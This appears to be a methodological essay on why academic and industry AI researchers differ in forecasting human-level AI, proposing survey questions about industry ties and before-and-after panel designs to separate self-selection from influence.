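Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, who rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 to 5. Academics averaged 3.27 on the statement that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI, compared with 3.57 for industry respondents and 1.57 for AI safety researchers. Over all nine statements, academics and industry respondents were 0.23 points apart on average, while academics and safety researchers were 0.96 apart. Respondents who saw future AI as a tool without goals of its own were more likely to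 think that we could simply switch it off, and they tended to know less about safety research.

The groups were small, and the averages are consistent with only 14 industry respondents and seven safety researchers. Most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme. Worrying about AI may also lead people to become familiar with safety research, rather than the other way around.

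Murphy and colleagues have indirect evidence on whether outlook affects forecasts. Among their expert respondents, 28% either had ties to effective altruism, a movement concerned with how to do the most good, or focused on AI safety in their work, compared with 14% of the people they first set out to reach. Reducing this group's weight from 28% to 12% did not meaningfully change the overall results. That is weak evidence that outlook matters little, because even if the group's members expected human-level AI ten years earlier than everyone else, the reweighting would have moved the average by just 1.6 years.

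Location may matter too. Some of the interviewees in Field and colleagues' study said that doubt about an intelligence explosion was widespread among researchers in China, Germany and Britain. One professor from China said the country's AI companies were interested in applications and profit. If he is right, engineers in Beijing and San Francisco could both be classified as industry researchers but have little else in common.

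Nearly everyone with regular access to unreleased models works for a lab, so access is closer to a more precise version of the sector variable than to a competing explanation. Access could become more important, since half of the 20 interviewees who gave a clear answer expected labs to keep models capable of AI research for internal use.

Explaining forecasts by prior belief can be circular. Someone who thinks current methods will lead to human-level AI has almost made a forecast already, so the belief unsurprisingly predicts the forecast.

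### Predictions for five groups

The explanations are easier to tell apart when academics are divided by their ties. Funded academics, in the next table, have company money but no company job. The figures are invented and show how many years away each group would put human-level AI:

| Explanation | Untied academics | Funded academics | Dual affiliates | Former lab staff | Present lab staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
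| The sectors never differed much | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Ties brought forecasts together | 21, once 30 | 21, once 28 | 20, once 24 | 20, once 21 | 20 |
| A difference persists | 30 | 28 | 22 | 20 | 18 |
| Access to unreleased models matters | 28 | 28 | 20 | 24 | 18 |
| Prior views matter | 15 or 35 | 15 or 35 | 15 or 35 | 15 or 35 | 15 or 35 |

If academic and industry forecasts never differed, or did but have since converged, all five groups will now give similar answers, and researchers can tell which only from older forecasts. If a difference persists, the closer a group is to the labs, the earlier its forecasts will be.

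If differences in forecasts come from access to unreleased systems, academics with industry funding would forecast like those with no industry ties, because a grant doesn't give them that access. Former lab staff would forecast more like other academics as their knowledge went out of date. Dual affiliates would forecast like lab staff only if their company job gave them access, as it does for Ines Halloran but not for a professor who advises a retailer.

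In the last row, believers forecast 15 years and sceptics forecast 35, wherever they work. The group averages could still differ, because believers may be more common at the labs. Organisers would have to compare people with similar earlier views to see that employment made no difference.

### Influence and self-selection

Suppose a survey finds the steady gradient in the third row, from 30 years among untied academics to 18 among lab staff. It would be tempting to conclude that working with companies makes people expect faster progress. But people who already expect fast progress may be more likely to seek company work, and companies may prefer to hire them. The difference between lab staff and untied academics is the sum of two parts:

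Observed difference = difference before anyone formed a tie + change caused by the tie

The observed 12 years could be split anywhere from 0 + 12 to 12 + 0. A single survey measures only the total, so surveying more people would not show the split.

Field and colleagues heard evidence of both self-selection and influence. Lab staff said that "deep believers" often joined the labs from academia. A former lab researcher attributed much of the difference to seeing how fast things moved and watching earlier objections turn out to be wrong. Academia may also influence its members. One professor said that academics who don't criticise an idea seem not to know enough about it. The forecasts of academics without industry ties are therefore not necessarily what people would believe if nobody had influenced them.

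Comparing staff by length of service does not solve the problem. Suppose 100 people join a lab, half of whom expect human-level AI in 10 years and half in 26, for an average of 18. If half of the more sceptical group leaves within three years, the average among those who remain falls to 15.3. Long-serving staff then expect human-level AI sooner than new recruits do, although nobody has changed their mind. Forecasts from former staff are just as ambiguous, because some may have left when they stopped believing in the lab's plans.

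Google's internal prediction markets, where staff traded contracts whose value depended on future events, provide some evidence on how an employer affects forecasts. *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* (Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2008) found that traders were too optimistic overall and that new employees were among the more optimistic. If the company had slowly made its staff more optimistic, long-serving employees should have been the most optimistic. The result fits better with enthusiasts joining and later calming down, although it could also mean that the most enthusiastic left. The optimism was stronger on days when Google's share price was rising, so mood or personal wealth may also have affected the forecasts.

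The same markets also gave evidence that people influenced their neighbours. Employees who sat within a few feet of each other tended to make the same trades at the same time, and Google (2008) reported that records of office moves showed the similarity beginning shortly after people became neighbours. This timing is much better evidence of influence than a single comparison would be, because like-minded people might have chosen to sit together. It isn't conclusive, because a company may seat people together when they start work on the same project, which would give them the same information.

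These results don't transfer directly to AI forecasts. The traders were also unusual, since Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz found that they were more likely than other staff to be engineers or have quantitative jobs. But as the office moves show, a study of AI researchers needs a record of what people thought before and after they joined a lab.

### A short list of questions about ties

Even a single survey could replace the academic and industry labels with something more useful. Seven questions would cover most of the ties that matter:

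1. In the past 12 months, what share of your working time did you spend on jobs at a university, a company that trains frontier models, another company, or elsewhere?
2. How many months in total have you worked for AI companies, including internships and periods of leave, and when did the most recent job end?
3. In the past three years, has an AI company paid for your research, your studies or your students? If so, roughly what share of the cost did it cover?
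4. Have you earned consulting or advisory fees from an AI company in the past three years?
5. Do you own shares or share options in an AI company, other than through a general investment fund?
6. In the past 12 months, have you used an AI model before its public release? If so, how long before?
7. Do you expect to apply for a job at an AI company in the next two years?

The last question gives a rough measure of self-selection. If academics who plan to join a lab already forecast like lab staff, the lab can't have caused much of the difference. But some of them may have picked up the labs' views from friends there, and not everyone who plans to apply will get a job.

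Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* asks employees when they started at the company and how much of their work involved AI tools 12 months earlier. A survey of forecasts could similarly ask people what they expected before their first company job. People probably remember their past opinions less reliably than their working habits, though. Someone who now expects human-level AI in 2032 may wrongly remember always having thought it was close.

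The questions about ties should come after the forecasts, so that respondents don't start by thinking of themselves as company people or independent academics. Organisers could also put these questions first for a random half of respondents and check whether the order changes the forecasts.

### Several labels and outside records

With these answers, organisers could report the same forecasts under several definitions of industry: any company work, most of one's working time, or current access to unreleased models. They could also compare untied academics directly with frontier lab staff. A gap that appears only in this direct comparison would suggest the broader groups hide a difference. If the gap is largest when people are divided by access, knowledge of unreleased models probably matters more than employment. Organisers should publish the definitions before they see the forecasts, so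 that they can't pick whichever one gives the most interesting result.

Organisers could check respondents' answers against the addresses on their papers, the funders in their acknowledgements, companies' lists of award winners and universities' reports of outside work. These records miss most company funding, so they can't replace the questions. But they cover people who never reply, so organisers can use them to see whether academics with ties are more likely to take part. The dates on papers can show which tie came first.

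Matching makes anonymity harder to protect. A professor of machine learning who has been on leave at a particular lab since March may be the only one. A separate organisation could hold the names and give the researchers only a code for each person, with dates and amounts in broad bands. The researchers could also agree not to publish results for groups of fewer than ten people, although this might keep them from reporting on some of the most interesting groups.

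### Comparing people before and after a move

As with applicants for company awards, organisers could separate influence from self-selection by collecting forecasts before and after. They would follow academics who take company jobs and compare them with academics who stay. For example:

| Group | Forecast before, in years | Forecast after, in years | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academics who join a lab | 22 | 17 | −5 |
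| Academics who stay | 27 | 24 | −3 |

The final gap between the forecasts of the academics who moved and those who stayed was seven years. Five years of that gap existed before anyone moved, and the move accounts for the other two. Without the academics who stayed as a comparison, the move would have seemed to account for a five-year change.

This calculation assumes that the forecasts of people who joined a lab would otherwise have changed as much as the forecasts of those who stayed in academia. That may not be true when the field is changing quickly, because a new model can affect people with different views by different amounts. On the Forecasting Research Institute's repeated question, superforecasters changed their forecasts almost twice as much as experts did over the same nine months. A better comparison group would be academics who join a lab a year or two later, since they probably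 had similar views to begin with. Organisers also need at least two forecasts from before the job change, because someone may apply to a lab just after an impressive release, when their expectations are unusually high, and then return to their usual view in the new job.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel could be a starting point for studying whether academics' forecasts change when they move to industry. Murphy and colleagues plan to run it for at least three years, repeat questions from the second year onwards and study what drives disagreement among experts. The main obstacle is the small number of academics likely to move. If the panel had 150 academics and 3.4% moved to industry each year, as in Akcigit and colleagues' payroll data for 2021, about 15 would move in three years. If individual changes in forecasts had a standard deviation of ten years, the study would have an 80% chance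 of detecting an effect of 7.6 years. To have the same chance of detecting an effect of three years, it would need about 950 academics, assuming none dropped out.

Doctoral students would be a more efficient group to follow, because so many of them join companies right after graduating. At the 2022 rates for new AI PhDs, about 400 of 560 students would go to companies and 110 to academia, enough to detect the same three-year effect soon after graduation. Only some would join frontier labs, so measuring the effect of those labs would take more students. Many would also do internships before graduating, so the first survey should take place early in the doctorate.

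Confidentiality could distort the results even in a large study. Some panel members already skip questions on which they have inside information, and academics who join labs may start doing the same or leave the panel. Suppose 40 academics join labs, and the 30 who keep answering make their forecasts four years earlier on average. If the other ten saw something striking and their forecasts became 12 years earlier, the average change across all 40 is six years. Labs could reduce the problem by giving staff written permission to forecast anonymously, as long as they don't explain their reasons.

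Tracking researchers' forecasts after they join a lab could also show how the lab influences them. If new staff's forecasts change mainly because they learn about the next models early, their former colleagues' forecasts should shift to match once those models are public. If the difference remains after several releases, the cause is more likely to be the lab's culture, its incentives or knowledge that never becomes public.

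A lab could test the effect of access more directly by asking academics to volunteer to try an unreleased model, then giving access to a randomly chosen half. Random selection would remove self-selection from the comparison, and nobody would have to change jobs. The organisers would have to collect everyone's forecasts before the public release, and the academics with access would need permission to give a numerical forecast without describing what they had seen.
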